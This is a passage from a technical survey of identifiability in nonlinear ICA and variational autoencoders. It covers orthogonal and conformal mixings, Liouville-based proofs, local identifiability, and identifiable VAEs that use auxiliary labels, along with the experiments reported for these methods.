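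A second difficulty is that the identity constrains only an average. Even if the right-hand side is diagonal, the dot products between the Jacobian's columns could be positive at some points and negative at others, or they could cancel against the curvature term. Allen therefore also assumes that JᵀJ and the curvature term are each diagonal at every point near the encoder's mean. Under this assumption, the columns are orthogonal throughout that neighbourhood, and to a first approximation the length of each column depends only on its own latent.

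IMA does not require that second property. In polar coordinates, for example, the columns are orthogonal, but the column for the angle has length r, which depends on the other source. The curvature term can also be nonzero at almost every point and still average to zero. Suppose the encoder is centred on the true angle and draws an angle that is off by δ. For an observation at radius R, the off-diagonal entry of Σᵢ (xᵢ − f̂ᵢ(z)) Hᵢ is then −R sin δ, which averages to zero because positive and negative values of δ are equally likely. A polar decoder can therefore satisfy the identity with a diagonal posterior while violating Allen's assumption.

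Allen acknowledges that the step from averages to individual points is not guaranteed, and suggests that this may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently.

### The role of β

Many of the VAEs known for disentangling images are β-VAEs, which put a weight β on the KL term. For a Gaussian decoder, dividing the objective by β leaves the KL term with weight 1 and the squared error with weight γ²/(2β). Reizinger and colleagues conclude that a β-VAE has the same optimum as an ordinary VAE with noise variance β/γ², so their theorem applies when γ/√β is large.

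Practitioners usually fix γ at 1 and report better disentanglement with β above 1. This is puzzling because raising β moves the model away from the low-noise limit. The table shows how much this can matter by giving the exact gap for a linear decoder whose two columns are 60 degrees apart.

| Noise variance β/γ² | Gap, columns of length 1 | Gap, columns of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.144 |
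| 1 | 0.032 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.131 |

The effect of noise on the penalty for non-orthogonality depends on the noise variance relative to the squared column length. Raising the variance from 0.01 to 4 almost removes the penalty when the columns are short, but hardly changes it when they are ten times as long. In an image, one latent can affect thousands of pixels and so have a very long column. Even a β above 1 may therefore leave the model close to the low-noise limit.

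This would explain why a larger β does little harm, but not why it helps. Allen proposes that a larger β widens the posteriors, so that each one covers more of the latent space and overlaps with its neighbours. The objective then constrains the decoder's derivatives over a larger region, and several observations constrain the decoder at the same points. This mechanism is plausible but has not been proved. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether the regime they study matches common practice.

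### Encoders with equal variances

A diagonal encoder can give each latent a different variance. Reizinger and colleagues conjecture that an *isotropic* encoder, which must give all latents the same variance at each x, would restrict the decoder further and make it conformal.

A short calculation supports this. Let L be the average of the squared column lengths at z₀. The best common variance is approximately 1/(γ²L), and as the noise vanishes the gap tends to

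(d/2) log L − log |det J|.

With an isotropic encoder, the gap equals the IMA contrast plus (d/2) log L − Σₖ log ‖Jₖ‖, where L is the mean squared length of the Jacobian's columns Jₖ. The added term is never negative, because the arithmetic mean of the squared lengths is at least their geometric mean, and it is zero only when all the columns have the same length. The gap is therefore zero everywhere exactly when the decoder is conformal. For example, the polar map at r = 2 has columns of lengths 1 and 2, so its IMA contrast is zero but its gap is log 1.25, or about 0.22 nats.

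Reizinger and colleagues also conjecture that if the true mixing is conformal, a VAE with an isotropic encoder and decoder can recover the true sources. This cannot hold for a standard Gaussian prior under the theorem's assumptions. A conformal map of the whole space can only shift, rotate or reflect, and uniformly scale it, so this is the linear case with equal eigenvalues, where the ELBO is the same for every rotation of the latents. The conjecture is more plausible for sources confined to a bounded region, where nonlinear conformal maps exist, or for non-Gaussian sources.

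## Which orthogonal mixings are identifiable

An orthogonal coordinate transformation (OCT) is a function whose Jacobian columns are orthogonal everywhere. A low-noise VAE favours decoders of this kind. If the true mixing function is an OCT, the sources are identifiable only if no other OCT fits the data equally well with independent latents that are mixtures of the true sources. Researchers have ruled out such an alternative for some kinds of OCT, but the question remains open for the full class.

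The proofs all use the map h = f̂⁻¹ ∘ f from the true sources to the recovered ones. The classes of mixings differ in the constraints they place on JᵀJ, the matrix of dot products between the columns of the mixing's Jacobian J. With three sources, this symmetric matrix has six distinct entries, so a class can impose at most six equations at each point.

| Class of mixing functions | Requirement on JᵀJ | Equations per point, three sources | Result |
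|---|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | Identity matrix | 6 | Identifiable |
| Conformal maps | Multiple of the identity | 5 | Identifiable |
| OCTs | Diagonal | 3 | Locally identifiable |
| Volume-preserving maps | Determinant 1 | 1 | Not even locally identifiable |

The positive results need further conditions on the sources.

### Local isometries

The columns of a local isometry's Jacobian are orthogonal and have length 1 everywhere, so the function preserves the length of every path. If there are as many observed variables as sources, it can only be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. Nonlinear examples need extra observed variables. One is rolling up a sheet of paper:

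x₁ = cos s₁, x₂ = sin s₁, x₃ = s₂,

with s₁ confined to less than a full turn. The columns (−sin s₁, cos s₁, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthonormal at every point.

Buchholz and colleagues credit the identifiability of local isometries to *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021). Suppose f and f̂ are local isometries onto the same surface. Then h = f̂⁻¹ ∘ f, which maps the sources to the surface and back, is a local isometry between spaces of equal dimension. It must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one. By Comon's theorem, if at most one source is Gaussian, h can only reorder the sources, flip their signs and shift them. It cannot rescale them, because it preserves lengths.

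The Gaussian condition is stronger than necessary for orthogonal mixings. Rotating two independent Gaussians with different variances makes them correlated, so identification fails only for Gaussian sources with equal variances.

### Conformal maps

A conformal map also has orthogonal columns of equal length, but the common length can vary from point to point. If f and f̂ are both conformal, so is h. With three or more sources, a theorem that Liouville published in 1850 leaves very few possibilities for h:

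h(s) = b + α A(s − a) / ‖s − a‖^ε,

where A is an orthogonal matrix, a and b are fixed vectors, α is a nonzero number, and ε is 0 or 2. If ε = 0, h is linear apart from a shift, and Comon's theorem applies again. If ε = 2, h contains an inversion, which sends points near a far away and distant points close to b.

Buchholz and colleagues proved that the inversion is impossible for three or more sources if at most one source is Gaussian and each has a positive, twice continuously differentiable density on some interval. The sources are then identifiable up to order, signs, a shift and a common scale factor.

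If each source ranges over a bounded interval, the sources together fill a box, and independent latents must fill a box too. An inversion bends a flat face into part of a sphere unless the plane of that face passes through a. Opposite faces of a box are parallel, so their planes cannot both pass through a, and so the image is not a box. For unbounded sources, the argument uses the fact that the mixed second derivatives of the log-density of independent variables are zero. Requiring this of both s and h(s) gives a set of differential equations. Their only solutions are densities proportional to powers of each coordinate, which have infinite total mass and so cannot be probability densities.

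*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives a shorter argument. Independence makes h preserve volume after a suitable elementwise reparameterisation, and a conformal map that preserves volume is an isometry. However, h is generally no longer conformal after the reparameterisation, so the argument works only when the sources and the latents are already uniform.

Two sources need separate treatment because there are far more conformal maps in the plane than in higher dimensions. If we write the sources as one complex number s₁ + i s₂, every complex-differentiable function with a nonzero derivative is conformal. Some of these functions map one rectangle onto another and distort everything inside. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that conformal mixtures of two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if one point of the mixing function is known. Buchholz and colleagues removed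 the need for a known point and eliminated the remaining rotation, assuming that each source lies in a bounded interval and that its density there is bounded above and below by positive constants.

The proof uses the corners of the rectangle. Because the densities are bounded above and away from zero, h cannot stretch or shrink areas by arbitrarily large factors. If h sent a corner to a non-corner point on a side, it would turn a right angle into a straight one. A conformal map can do this only if its stretching factor falls to zero at that corner, which the density bounds rule out, so corners must map to corners. The Schwarz–Christoffel formula, which describes conformal maps onto polygons, then implies that h is linear.

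With equal numbers of sources and observed variables, these theorems cover little nonlinear mixing. By Liouville's theorem, a conformal map of ten variables has 66 free parameters, fewer than the 110 of a general affine map. The class of conformal maps is much broader when the observed variables outnumber the sources. For three or more sources, a corollary also allows each source to be distorted separately before the conformal map. The sources are then recovered up to order and elementwise reparameterisation. The corollary excludes data that a conformal map could have produced from independent sources of which two or more are Gaussian.

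The sources need not be independent if the shape of the region they occupy is known. For conformal mixtures of three or more sources, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves that the sources can be recovered up to the rotations and reflections that map this region onto itself, provided the region is bounded and no inversion maps it onto itself. For a cube, these rotations and reflections only reorder and flip the axes. The result does not cover a ball, because some inversions map it onto itself.

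### Two orthogonal mixings with the same Gaussian data

Outside the conformal class, the sources can be undetermined even if they are independent and the mixing is orthogonal. For instance, if the observations are two independent standard Gaussians, the sources could be those same Gaussians, with the identity as the mixing function. The sources could also be polar coordinates, with a uniform angle and a radius that has the Rayleigh density r exp(−r²/2).

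Excluding Gaussian sources does not remove the ambiguity, because both models can be rewritten as OCTs of sources that are uniform on (0, 1). The first becomes

x₁ = Φ⁻¹(s₁), x₂ = Φ⁻¹(s₂),

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian's distribution function. The second becomes

x₁ = r cos 2πz₂, x₂ = r sin 2πz₂, with r = √(−2 log(1 − z₁)),

which programmers know as the Box–Muller method for generating Gaussian random numbers. The source values (0.9, 0.6) in the first model correspond to about (0.57, 0.03) in the second, and (0.9, 0.9) corresponds to (0.81, 0.13). Changing s₂ alone changes both z₁ and z₂. No amount of data can tell us which pair is the true one.

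Buchholz and colleagues proved that every rotation-invariant distribution with a smooth density, not only the Gaussian, can arise from independent uniform sources through an OCT built from polar coordinates. In three dimensions, the sources are in effect a radius, a latitude and a longitude. The data look the same from every direction, so any axis can serve as the line through the poles, and the latitude and longitude are therefore not identifiable.

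The theorems for narrower classes exclude the Gaussian example in different ways. No elementwise reparameterisation can make polar coordinates a local isometry, because the length of the Jacobian column for the angle depends on the radius. The identity is a local isometry, but it would need two Gaussian sources of equal variance, which violates the conditions of Comon's theorem.

Requiring the mixing to be conformal does not by itself exclude the example. If log r replaces r as a source, both columns of the polar map's Jacobian have length r, so the map is conformal. The theorem for two sources rules out this pair because it requires bounded sources, whereas log r and the two Gaussians are all unbounded. If log r and the angle are restricted to bounded intervals, the example fails because the data fill a sector of a ring instead of a rectangle, so x₁ and x₂ are no longer independent.

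Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions, like Gaussian sources in linear ICA. They require the mixing function and the source distribution to match exactly, and the polar map sends the whole edge z₁ = 0 of the square to the origin, so it is not invertible on that edge. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that for typical combinations of an OCT and a source distribution, the sources are identifiable up to order and elementwise reparameterisation.

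### Local identifiability of OCTs

Liouville's theorem does not help with this conjecture because the class of OCTs is too large. With four sources, one can mix the first two with any conformal map of the plane and the last two with another, then apply a conformal map to all four results. The composition is an OCT, and no finite list of parameters describes all such functions.

Buchholz and colleagues proved a weaker property that they call local identifiability. Let the sources be uniform on the unit cube. Consider two families of mixing functions from the same class, fₜ and gₜ, that vary analytically with a parameter t such as time, and suppose that

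- f₀ = g₀;
- fₜ(s) and gₜ(s) have the same distribution for every t;
- fₜ(s) = gₜ(s) for every t and every s within some fixed distance ε > 0 of the cube's boundary.

The class is locally identifiable if these conditions always imply that fₜ = gₜ for every t. "Local" refers to gradual changes away from the boundary. These changes may become large and affect most of the cube.

The implication holds for OCTs. Someone who knows the mixing function at the start, and its behaviour near the boundary throughout, could use unlabelled data to track the function as it drifts. The implication fails for unrestricted functions, because one can rotate the sources inside a small ball within the cube by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the ball's surface. This keeps the sources' distribution uniform and changes nothing near the cube's boundary.

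The proof for OCTs turns the question into one about waves. Suppose the true mixing does not change, and let X be the velocity with which the latents would have to move through the cube as gₜ departs from f. Keeping the distribution uniform requires

Σᵢ ∂Xᵢ/∂sᵢ = 0.

Keeping the columns orthogonal requires, for every i ≠ j,

λᵢ ∂Xᵢ/∂sⱼ + λⱼ ∂Xⱼ/∂sᵢ = 0,

where λᵢ is the squared length of column i. Dividing the second equation by λⱼ, differentiating with respect to sⱼ, summing over j and using the first equation gives

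∂²Xᵢ/∂sᵢ² = Σ_{j≠i} ∂/∂sⱼ ( (λᵢ/λⱼ) ∂Xᵢ/∂sⱼ ).

This is a wave equation with sᵢ as time. Nothing moves near the face sᵢ = 0, so the solution and its derivative in sᵢ are both zero there, and the solution stays zero throughout the cube.

Without the third condition, Xᵢ has to vanish only on the two faces where sᵢ is 0 or 1, and a standing wave might fit between them, as on a string fixed at both ends. Buchholz and colleagues ruled this out for one simple case, a mixing function that stretches each axis by its own factor μᵢ and then rotates the result. In that case, a standing wave requires an exact relation with integer coefficients between the numbers 1/μᵢ², which randomly drawn stretch factors satisfy with probability zero. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that the third condition is unnecessary for most OCTs.

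A small experiment used two sources and polar coordinates whose scales changed gradually. A normalising flow started from the correct mixing function and followed the changing data in ten steps. The flow matched the data closely with or without a penalty on the IMA contrast, but it stayed near the true sources only with the penalty.

A VAE starts from random weights and has no access to the true mixing function, so the theorem is useful for a VAE mainly because it excludes a continuous path of equally good solutions that differ only in the interior. It does not exclude separate solutions elsewhere. In the Gaussian example, rotating the data gives a continuous path of OCTs, which falls outside the theorem only because the rotation also moves points near the boundary. The theorem does not apply to the polar alternative, which differs from the first model from the start.

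### Volume-preserving maps

Other researchers had proposed restricting nonlinear ICA to volume-preserving functions, whose Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere. Buchholz and colleagues showed that this restriction leaves the sources unidentifiable for any source distribution with a twice differentiable density and a bounded gradient, even if that distribution is known.

For two sources with joint density p, let every point of source space move with velocity

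(∂p/∂s₂, −∂p/∂s₁).

This velocity runs along the contour lines of p, so each point keeps its density. Its divergence is zero, so the motion also preserves area. The joint distribution of the sources therefore never changes, so they remain independent. A mixing function that first undoes the motion and then applies f still has determinant 1. For two standard Gaussians, the contours are circles and the motion is a rotation whose speed depends on the radius. For other distributions, the contours have other shapes, but following them still generally mixes the sources.

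The motion can also vanish outside a chosen region, so the class is not locally identifiable either. Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to rigid solids, which can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to fluids, which can also be stirred.

*Some Remarks on Identifiability of Independent Component Analysis in Restricted Function Classes* (Buchholz, 2023) identifies an error in earlier work on this kind of problem and argues that the error cannot be fixed, because the method of proof is too weak to establish identifiability. The paper also extends the technique of moving sources along a flow and uses it to give a counterexample to another published identifiability result.

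### A theorem for general orthogonal Jacobians

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (ICML 2026) goes beyond local identifiability and states that, for general OCTs, independent sources are identifiable up to order and elementwise reparameterisation. The theorem requires orthogonal columns, at most one Gaussian source, and three further conditions.

- The mixing function is invertible and real-analytic, so a convergent power series describes it around every point.
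- It behaves regularly up to the boundary. If we replace each source by its percentile, so that the sources fill the unit cube, the mixing function must extend analytically to the closed cube, with linearly independent Jacobian columns even on the faces. The theorem allows a rotation of the sources beforehand if it leaves their distribution and the columns' lengths unchanged.
- There is no "purely joint variation" between any two mixing functions in the class.

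Dividing each column of a mixing function's Jacobian by its length gives a matrix Q with orthonormal columns. If two mixing functions f and f̂ produce the same surface, the matrix R = Q_f̂ᵀQ_f, with both factors evaluated at the same observation, describes how one set of columns is rotated relative to the other. The last requirement is that if the derivatives of R with respect to each single source vanish at a point, to every order, then all mixed derivatives vanish there too.

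The proof uses percentile coordinates, in which h maps the unit cube onto itself. Because h is smooth and invertible up to the boundary, it sends faces to faces. As a point moves along one face, its image stays on a single face, so one latent does not change with any source that varies along the original face. One column of R therefore has only one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

An edge lies on d − 1 faces, which fixes d − 1 columns of R, and orthogonality fixes the last. R is therefore a signed permutation matrix at every point of the edge. R varies continuously, so it cannot jump from one such matrix to another and is constant along the edge. At a corner, d edges meet, one in each coordinate direction, so all derivatives of R with respect to a single source vanish there. By the last requirement, the mixed derivatives vanish as well. An analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at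 one point is constant, so R is the same signed permutation throughout the cube, and each latent depends on only one source.

Most of this argument doesn't use independence, and a second version of the theorem drops that assumption. The sources may depend on one another, but they must be bounded, and every combination of their values must be possible. The paper's example is altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature but can still occur in unusual combinations, such as in a heated room on a mountain. After elementwise reparameterisation the sources still fill a cube, so the reasoning about faces, edges and corners applies unchanged.

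### How restrictive are the extra conditions?

The boundary regularity condition excludes the Gaussian example because Φ⁻¹ sends the edges of the square to infinity and the polar map collapses one edge to a point. The limit on Gaussian sources could not exclude it, because the example also exists with uniform sources. Boundary regularity also restricts the theorem to bounded data, since a continuous function on a closed cube is bounded. Even the trivial mixture x = s falls outside the theorem if the independent sources are unbounded, although linear ICA handles this case easily when they are non-Gaussian.

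The condition on joint variation is harder to justify because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. For any two models that generate the same data, the other conditions imply that all single-source derivatives of R vanish at any corner used in the proof. The joint-variation condition then holds for that pair only if R is constant, which means that the two models already agree up to order and elementwise reparameterisation.

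An example with two sources shows that the version for dependent sources is false without it. Let s₁ and s₂ be uniform on the unit square, let the mixing function be the identity, and define

z₁ = s₁ + 0.2 sin(πs₁) cos(πs₂).

The second latent, z₂, is constant along each curve that crosses the contour lines of z₁ at right angles, and its value is the height at which that curve leaves the left edge of the square. The left and right edges are contour lines of z₁, and the bottom and top edges are two of the crossing curves, so every combination of z₁ and z₂ in the unit square occurs. The map from z to x is analytic, invertible and regular up to the boundary, and its Jacobian has orthogonal columns by construction. Yet z₁ mixes the sources, since when s₁ is 0.5, z₁ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as s₂ rises from 0 to 1.

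In this example R is a rotation whose angle is zero along all four edges and nonzero inside. The condition on joint variation forbids a class that contains both models, but it does not determine which one to discard. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* defends the condition as part of the definition of a separate factor, since an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would be "a mechanism belonging to no factor". That definition is reasonable, but we would need to know the true mixing function to check whether the function satisfies it. For independent sources, the new latents would also have to be independent. The conjecture by Buchholz and colleagues concerns whether typical OCTs have such alternatives, which the condition on joint variation settles by assumption.

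### The experiment with 720 flows

The paper tested its theorems on synthetic mixtures of 3, 6 and 9 sources. The sources were either independent and uniform, or strongly dependent with a uniform component added so that every combination of values could occur. Half of the mixtures were conformal. The others were more general OCTs built from polar, elliptic and parabolic coordinates, surfaces of revolution and inversions. Each dataset had 10,000 samples. For each setting, the researchers trained 30 normalising flows with a penalty on the IMA contrast and 30 without, for a total of 720 models.

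All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but only the penalised ones came close to recovering the sources. With six independent sources, the average Spearman-based MCC was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it. Results for dependent sources were similar. Earlier tests of the penalty had mostly used conformal mixtures, so this is the best evidence so far that orthogonality also helps with more general OCTs.

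Recovery was worse with nine sources. In many failed runs, the latent region had folded onto itself, and training could not undo the fold. The researchers added a second penalty to reduce such failures. It penalizes sending points near the boundary outside the expected region, so it requires some prior knowledge of that region. The flows were therefore trained with a penalty that is absent when a VAE is trained only on its ELBO.

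The experiment also cannot confirm the condition on joint variation. In the example with the square, the correlation between z₁ and s₁ is still 0.94. An average MCC of about 0.96 could therefore come from mild distortions of this kind or from a mixture of perfect and failed runs.

### Allen's conditions and flat surfaces

Allen reaches identifiability by restricting the decoder further. Two conditions must hold at almost every point:

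- the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal;
- the length of column k depends only on latent k.

Allen proved that these conditions are equivalent to a definition of disentanglement in which the density of the decoder's outputs splits into independent factors, one along the curve each latent traces. When the true mixing function and the decoder both satisfy the conditions and produce the same distribution, the sources are identifiable up to order and sign if both models use a standard Gaussian prior, and up to order and elementwise reparameterisation if they use other factorised priors.

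Together the two conditions make the decoder a local isometry after elementwise reparameterisation. Replace each latent zₖ by the distance that the decoder's output travels as zₖ increases,

tₖ(zₖ) = ∫ ‖∂f̂/∂zₖ‖ dzₖ.

This is a function of zₖ alone, because the length of column k does not depend on the other latents. If we use tₖ as the coordinate instead of zₖ, every column has length 1 and the columns are still orthogonal. Allen's result therefore concerns the class that Horan and colleagues studied, except that each source is first distorted separately.

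Allen replaces the usual limit on Gaussian sources with a condition on second derivatives. In the coordinates tₖ, the log-density's matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. If the diagonal entries all differ at almost every point, the data determine the directions of the axes. Two standard Gaussians with columns of equal length don't meet this condition, because both entries are the same everywhere. With columns of different lengths they do, as in the linear case. Polar coordinates satisfy only the orthogonality condition, so the Gaussian example based on them does not arise.

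Many plausible mixings violate the condition on column lengths. Longitude and latitude on a globe violate it because a degree of longitude covers less distance near the poles than at the equator. The position and size of an object in an image also violate it. When there are as many observed variables as sources, as in the low-noise theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, a mixing that satisfies both conditions everywhere must have the form x = R t(s) + b, where R is orthogonal and t acts elementwise. Such data are a linear mixture of the independent variables tₖ(sₖ), which linear ICA can already separate if at most one is Gaussian.

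## Identifiability from labels, time or other side information

The results so far restrict the mixing function. The sources can be identifiable under almost any mixing if each observation comes with a second observed variable u, such as a class label or a time segment, that changes the sources' distributions. The mixing function then only has to be smooth and injective (no two source vectors produce the same observation). The columns of its Jacobian need not be orthogonal, so the units of the observed variables no longer matter.

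### How a change in the sources exposes a false solution

In the earlier two-label example, a rotation kept the latents independent under the first label but not under the second. Each additional value of u adds constraints of this kind.

Two values are not enough in general. Suppose the variances are (1, 1) under the first label and (2, 4) under the second. The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is

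s₁²/4 + 3s₂²/8 + constant,

which stays the same along ellipses. Imagine moving the points of source space around these ellipses, at speeds that leave the first distribution unchanged. The second distribution doesn't change either, because on each ellipse its density is a fixed multiple of the first. The moved sources are therefore independent under both labels, yet they are nonlinear mixtures of the originals. A third label with variances (4, 2) exposes the mixing, because its density ratio to the first label varies along the ellipses.

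The same idea works for any invertible mixing without noise. The log-density of x is the log-density of the sources minus a term for how much f stretches volume at that point. This term is the same for every u, so it cancels when we compare two values:

log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σᵢ [ log pᵢ(sᵢ|u) − log pᵢ(sᵢ|u₀) ].

The left side depends only on the data, so we can estimate it without knowing f. Each value of u beyond the first gives another equation for the same sources.

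### Time-contrastive learning and auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, applied this idea to time series with nonstationary sources (sources whose distributions change over time). Their method cuts the series into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment a data point came from. The network's final layer is a linear classifier on n learnt features.

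A perfect classifier has to compute the log-density ratios above. If the sources are Gaussian and only their variances change, these ratios are weighted sums of s₁², …, s_n². If the variances also change independently enough, the learnt features must be linear combinations of these squares. Linear ICA can separate the squares if they are independent over the whole series. Hyvärinen and Morioka showed that the signs of the sources are also identifiable, because the mixing is invertible.

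Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the approach from time segments to any observed variable u that makes the sources conditionally independent. They train a classifier to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. For n sources, they proved recovery up to order and elementwise functions if at least 2n + 1 values of u change the source distributions in sufficiently different ways. This condition cannot hold when u changes only the variances of Gaussian sources, and their theory left a linear ambiguity in such simple cases.

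### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem and colleagues brought side information into the VAE by letting the prior depend on u. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses the prior

p(z|u) = Πᵢ [ Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u) ] · exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) ), with j running from 1 to k.

This is an exponential family for each latent. The functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, are fixed, and u changes only their coefficients λᵢⱼ(u). Qᵢ is also fixed, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. For a Gaussian with mean zero and a changing variance σ², k is 1, the statistic is z² and its coefficient is −1/(2σ²). If the mean changes too, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z².

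In practice, a third network computes the prior's parameters from u, and the encoder receives both x and u. Training maximises

ELBO(x, u) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x, u) ‖ p(z|u) ).

The main theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues assumes that the data follow this model and that:

- the noise added to f(z) is independent of z and u, and its characteristic function is nonzero almost everywhere;
- f is injective;
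- the statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and for each latent they are linearly independent on every set of positive measure;
- there are nk + 1 distinct values u₀, …, u_nk for which the nk × nk matrix

L = ( λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u₀) )

is invertible, where λ(u) is the vector of all nk coefficients.

Gaussian noise meets the first condition, which makes it possible to prove the theorem by comparing the noiseless models. The theorem allows fewer latents than observed variables, unlike the low-noise theorem of Reizinger and colleagues. With ten Gaussian sources, it requires 11 values of u if only the variances change, and 21 if the means change as well.

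Under these conditions, any two models that give the same p(x|u) for every u satisfy

T(s) = A T̃(z) + c,

where T and T̃ are the two models' vectors of statistics, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. Recovery is therefore up to a linear map, but the map acts on the statistics and not on the sources themselves.

Two further theorems remove the mixing between sources, leaving only order and elementwise functions:

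- For k ≥ 2, the statistics must be twice differentiable, and f must have all its second-order cross derivatives.
- For k = 1, the statistic must not be monotonic, and f must have continuous partial derivatives.

### Changing variances and changing means

Take two Gaussian sources with mean zero and three labels, under which their variances are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). The coefficients −1/(2σ²) are (−1/2, −1/2), (−1/8, −1/2) and (−1/2, −1/8). Subtracting the first pair from the other two gives

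L = [[3/8, 0], [0, 3/8]],

which is invertible. For any other model of the same kind that fits the data, the main theorem gives

s₁² = a z₁² + b z₂² + c.

The left side reaches its minimum of zero along a curve in the plane of z₁ and z₂, since s₂ can take any value while s₁ is zero. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at only one point, and if either were negative, it would have no minimum. One of them must therefore be zero, so s₁² is a multiple of z₁² or z₂². Since the map between the models is continuous and invertible, s₁ is a multiple of that latent. The same argument applies to s₂, so this model recovers the sources up to order and scale. The proof for k = 1 generalises this argument.

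The matrix L can be invertible even when all the variances rise and fall together. Khemakhem and colleagues give the example of a single positive number u, with variances u and u². The coefficient pairs lie on a curve that no straight line meets at more than two points, so any three distinct values of u make L invertible. If the variances were u and 2u, the pairs would lie on a straight line and L would always be singular. Rescaling the second source would then make both variances equal at every u, so a rotation of the sources would be undetectable.

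Changing the means alone leaves a linear ambiguity. Suppose both variances are 1 under all three labels and the means are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). L is again invertible, but the statistic is now z itself, which is monotonic. A 45-degree rotation moves the means to about (0, 0), (2.1, 2.1) and (−2.1, 2.1), and the latents are still independent Gaussians with variance 1 under every label. A model with the rotated means and a decoder that undoes the rotation therefore generates the same data. Adding labels that also change only the means doesn't remove the ambiguity.

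Assuming that the sources are also independent in the pooled data, where labels are ignored, can remove this ambiguity. The assumption holds here if we add a fourth label with means (3, 3) and make all four labels equally common. The pooled sources are not Gaussian, so linear ICA can find the correct rotation. The iVAE does not assume this pooled independence, which often fails when there are few labels. With only the first three labels, for example, the pooled sources are correlated.

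For Gaussian sources whose means and variances both change, Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen (2025), in *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation*, proved recovery up to order, scale and a constant shift. The theorem for k ≥ 2 already makes each latent depend on a single source, with

z = a s + b s² + c.

The same theorem makes z² a combination of s and s². Squaring the formula for z produces the term b²s⁴, so b must be zero.

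| What u changes in n Gaussian sources | Values of u in the theorem | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | n + 1 | Up to a linear map and a shift |
| Variances only, with means of zero | n + 1 | Up to order and scale |
| Means and variances | 2n + 1 | Up to order, scale and a shift |

### What maximising the ELBO guarantees

These theorems cover the model but not its training. The consistency theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues extends them to ELBO training with unlimited data. It also assumes that the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior p(z|x, u) and that training maximises the ELBO over both the model and the encoder.

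The usual diagonal Gaussian encoder rarely meets the first premise when the decoder is nonlinear. The iVAE is identifiable because of the auxiliary variable u, not because of the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, which favours orthogonal decoders. Any remaining gap can therefore move the optimum away from the true sources.

### The original experiments

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. They drew the variances of the Gaussian sources at random for each segment, mixed the sources with a four-layer neural network and added a little noise. With five sources and five observed variables, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TC-VAE (which penalises dependence between latents) all failed to recover the sources.

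The difference was also large in an example with 10 sources, 40 observed variables and 4,000 samples per segment. The correlations between sources and matched latents averaged 0.95 for the iVAE, 0.58 for the VAE, 0.62 for the β-VAE and 0.73 for the β-TC-VAE. Only the iVAE received the segment labels, so the comparison measures the value of side information and does not show that the iVAE is a better method for unlabelled data. The iVAE succeeded with a diagonal Gaussian encoder, which suggests that a modest violation of the posterior premise does not necessarily prevent recovery.

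The iVAE did slightly better than time-contrastive learning on similar data with 10 to 50 segments. In a second test, the mean of one source differed strongly between segments, and one observed variable contained this source unmixed. A classifier could then recognise the segment from that variable alone, without unmixing the others. Time-contrastive learning failed on these data, but the iVAE, which has to model the full distribution of x, still recovered the sources.

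The ELBO also proved useful for choosing a model when the true sources are unknown. With 80 observed variables and 15 sources, the ELBO improved little beyond about 15 latents. Across different network sizes and training settings, models with a higher ELBO tended to have a higher MCC.

The one test on real data used brain scans of a single man on 84 successive days, with the day as u. Khemakhem and colleagues used the recovered sources to infer which of six brain regions influence which others. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but indirect effects could explain both. The results are only weak evidence that the method recovered the true sources, because nobody knows what those sources are.

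The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations. The authors later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although the iVAE still performed better than an ordinary VAE in their experiments with discrete data.

Mita, Filippone and Michiardi (2021), in *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations*, trained iVAEs on four standard image datasets and supplied all the true factors as u. The models often fell short of the maximum disentanglement scores, which Mita and colleagues attribute to approximate posteriors, imperfect optimisation or limited data. The theorem also does not cover this test, because u fixes every factor exactly. The sources then have no remaining variation, so p(s|u) is not a density of the required form. Their own variant, which learns the prior with a second VAE trained on u, scored higher than the iVAE in most comparisons.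 A version for partly labelled data, which predicts missing values of u from the image, outperformed a β-VAE when only 1% of the images were labelled.

### Autoregressive sources in space and time

Earlier versions of the iVAE for time series and spatial data needed the variances of the sources to change. They also ignored the information in previous observations. Sipilä and colleagues removed both limitations for sources that follow an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier values at the same place:

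zᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t) + Σᵣ γᵢᵣ(t) [ zᵢ(t − r) − μᵢ(t − r) ] + ωᵢ(t).

Here μᵢ is a trend, the coefficients γᵢᵣ determine how strongly past values persist, and ωᵢ is fresh noise. All three may also vary with location. The model conditions on previous observations and on u, which encodes the time and place.

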